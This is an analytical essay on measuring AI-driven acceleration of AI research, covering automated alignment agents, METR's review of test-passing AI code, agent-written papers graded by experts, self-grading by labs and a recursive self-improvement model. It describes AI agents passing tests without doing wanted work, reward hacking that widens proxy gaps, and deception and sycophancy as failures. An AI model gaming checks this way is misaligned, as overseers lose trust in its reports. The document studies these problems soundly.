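Some research questions that sound open-ended can also be scored numerically. One is whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to do with systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and scored each training method by the share of that gap it recovered.

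Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents that proposed and ran their own experiments and shared their findings recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, so the results are not directly comparable. Anthropic also reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", which the score could not measure because it came from smaller models.

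*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested for transfer more thoroughly. Agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, the agents proposed training data and methods meant to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely keeping the model's general ability.

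The best methods also reduced the bad behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations designed to provoke it, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while the humans had to propose theirs in one go. But the agents did no better starting from the humans' ideas than from their own, so a lack of good starting ideas doesn't seem to have held them back.

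These results are good evidence that a score can guide useful research when people have already defined the problem well. The title's "well-characterized" is an important qualification, because people had built the benchmarks before the agents started. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise. It warns about errors that both the people and the agents miss. A research programme could then produce a convincing case that the next model is safe that contains a serious mistake, even if nobody intended to deceive anyone.

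### Code that passes the tests

Software seems to be among the easiest parts of AI research to check, since a project's tests either pass or fail. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a bug report from a real open-source project and runs the project's tests on the agent's fix. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three such projects to review 296 AI-written contributions and say which they would accept, The Decoder reports.

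Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. Reed relies on this result, but it is narrower than he implies. The agents dated from between mid-2024 and late 2025, and they could not revise their work after a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor would. METR therefore does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The result is stronger evidence against using the tests as a training signal, because if a developer had rewarded these agents for passing, about half of the rewards would have gone to code that the maintainers did not want.

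Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that programmers write the tests in an open-source contribution to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a correct solution that works differently. It adds that such flaws have recently become easier to find. Better models could therefore help repair the tests used to train their successors, although a person would still have to decide what counts as a flaw.

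### Papers marked by the people who knew the answer

No program can grade a research paper, so Kirgis and colleagues used human reviewers who had already studied the same questions. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so an agent could not look up the findings. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

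The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The engineering had gone well. The agents read the literature, repaired crashed servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only to handle logistical problems, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

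The failures were in judgement. One question was whether researchers can control a model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer called this measure weak and possibly circular.

The other agent had to design an alarm that sounds when a model's accuracy drops because new data differ from the old. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. The reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The simpler alarm the agent recommended scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on real data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

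Both agents supplied code to reproduce their results, so a program that reran the experiments would presumably have passed both papers. The papers' faults were in what the agents chose to measure and what they concluded from it.

A copy of the model did better as a judge. It was given only the finished paper and a conference review form, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It also identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign of a generation–verification gap in AI research, and note that a reliable judge could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning.

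These results don't show whether the judge is reliable, because both papers were bad and a judge that rejected everything would have behaved the same way. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Accurate criticism didn't help much either, because the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims even though the reviewers' objections called for a new approach.

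Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained to predict acceptance would therefore learn partly from chance outcomes.

The study is limited because it covers only two papers and because the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. They plan to test newer models, and the result may not last.

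The project also included a small attempt at self-improvement with no score to guide it. The researchers asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to study the agents' early failures and improve the software that ran the agents. It made broad changes based on a single result, and none seemed to address the main problems.

### Laboratories that grade with their own models

Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside the companies, and some of it depends on a company's own models as judges. Here are four of Anthropic's measures, with the source of each grade:

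| Measure | Change | What supplies the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on the training-code task | About 3 times (May 2025) to about 52 times (April 2026) | A timer and fixed correctness checks |
| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | About 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026 | A Claude model |
| Proposing a better next step than a researcher took | 51% (November 2025) to 64% (April 2026) | A Claude model that can see how the session ended |
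| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) to 26% (August 2026) | Claude models |

In the figures on coding sessions, a session counts as successful if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. A session with a mistake that the user never noticed would probably count as successful too.

For the next-step measure, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Because these moments were chosen for their bad human choices, the 64% figure doesn't show how often the model would outperform researchers in general. With 129 cases, it also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

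To check for bias, the company repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it does not simply favour models over people. A milder bias could remain, since nobody knows how often a neutral judge would have preferred them. A Claude judge may also overlook the same problems as the Claude models it assesses.

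The last row comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company published in September 2026 in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company said it used its own models to make the ratings. Work that Claude "leads" still takes place under human supervision, so 26% is not the share of research that runs without people. If successive models are equally generous in their ratings, the bias would mostly cancel out of the trend, but if newer models rate work like their own more generously, part of the rise is an artefact of the grader.

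Outsiders cannot easily repeat these measurements, because they depend on private records of employees' work. Independent checks have covered related questions: METR tested agents on NanoGPT and asked maintainers about AI-written code, and Kirgis and colleagues had experts grade AI-written papers. All three results were less impressive than one would expect from the companies' figures, although the tasks and models differed.

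Companies also do not always document their claims. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in OpenAI's 81-page report on the model's capabilities and risks.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have made a rough estimate of how strongly AI progress now feeds on itself. In their basic account, more capable AI adds to research effort, more research effort produces more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

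*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is how much algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort, *e* is how much research effort responds to AI capability, and *c* is how much AI capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. Here *r* is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. Estimates of how the index rises with computing power put *c* at about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The condition then requires *e* to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived.

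If a model gains one point on the index, research becomes 9% more productive. That eventually makes algorithms 9% more efficient, which adds about 0.6 of a point. That gain adds another 0.34, which adds 0.2, and so on, until the total, including the original point, levels off at about 2.4. At 15%, each point would add another whole point, and the index could keep rising at a steady rate with the same people and chips.

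The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It relies on workers' self-reported productivity gains, which were 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey and about 4 times at Anthropic. Developers often overestimate such gains. The value of *r* may also be too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than algorithms are improving, *r* is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

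Cunningham and colleagues, however, see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

People stay in this loop, choosing problems and judging results, so even a figure above 15% would not mean that AI could improve without them. The model also separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into the loop, so AI could get better at improving algorithms ever faster while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think such an acceleration would plausibly cover tasks that are easy to verify, including much of mathematics and coding.

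The other is that AI may speed up only some parts of training a model. If the costs of two necessary parts add up, overall efficiency *A* follows

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the parts. Suppose the parts cost the same, and AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient while the other stays as it was. The total cost then falls by 49%, and further work on the improved part is worth almost nothing. Some parts also have low ceilings, since a kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at best double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth that may stall. They think the largest gains will come where checking is cheap, as in running finished models more efficiently, and smaller ones where it is expensive, as in designing new architectures.

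### Is a stand-in good enough?

Anthropic's account of how AI research has worked so far supports relying on measurable targets. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, it matters little that agents write poor conference papers. Kirgis and colleagues, who tested agents on open-ended research, concede that they do not know how much of the leading companies' work depends on that kind of research.

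Past experience also suggests that improvements on narrow measures bring broader ones. Scores on the Epoch index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. If a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as more compute, then an agent that works only on efficiency should raise scores across many subjects. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency and compute are not interchangeable, including an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Experiments on small models may then be a poor guide to large ones, and could lead an automated researcher to discard an idea that would have worked at scale.

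The objection that a system would improve only on the proxy is strongest when a score stands in for something else. SWE-bench used tests as a proxy for maintainers' approval, and agents could pass the tests without earning that approval. If a loop trained against such a score for long enough, reward hacking would probably widen the gap. Developers care about run time and cost directly, so the objection is weaker there, provided the faster program still does the same job. Google's kernel would have saved the same 1% even if nobody had understood how it worked.

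Efficiency alone probably can't keep a loop going indefinitely, because of the ceilings, but it can free up compute for a lot of other research. A company that halves the compute needed for training can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If those experiments aim at better models and not only more efficient ones, somebody has to choose the tests that define "better". The work on the ten alignment failures is the most encouraging case, because the gains carried over to tests that the agents had not optimised for. But people chose those tests too, and a system that kept improving would need new ones whenever it outgrew the old.
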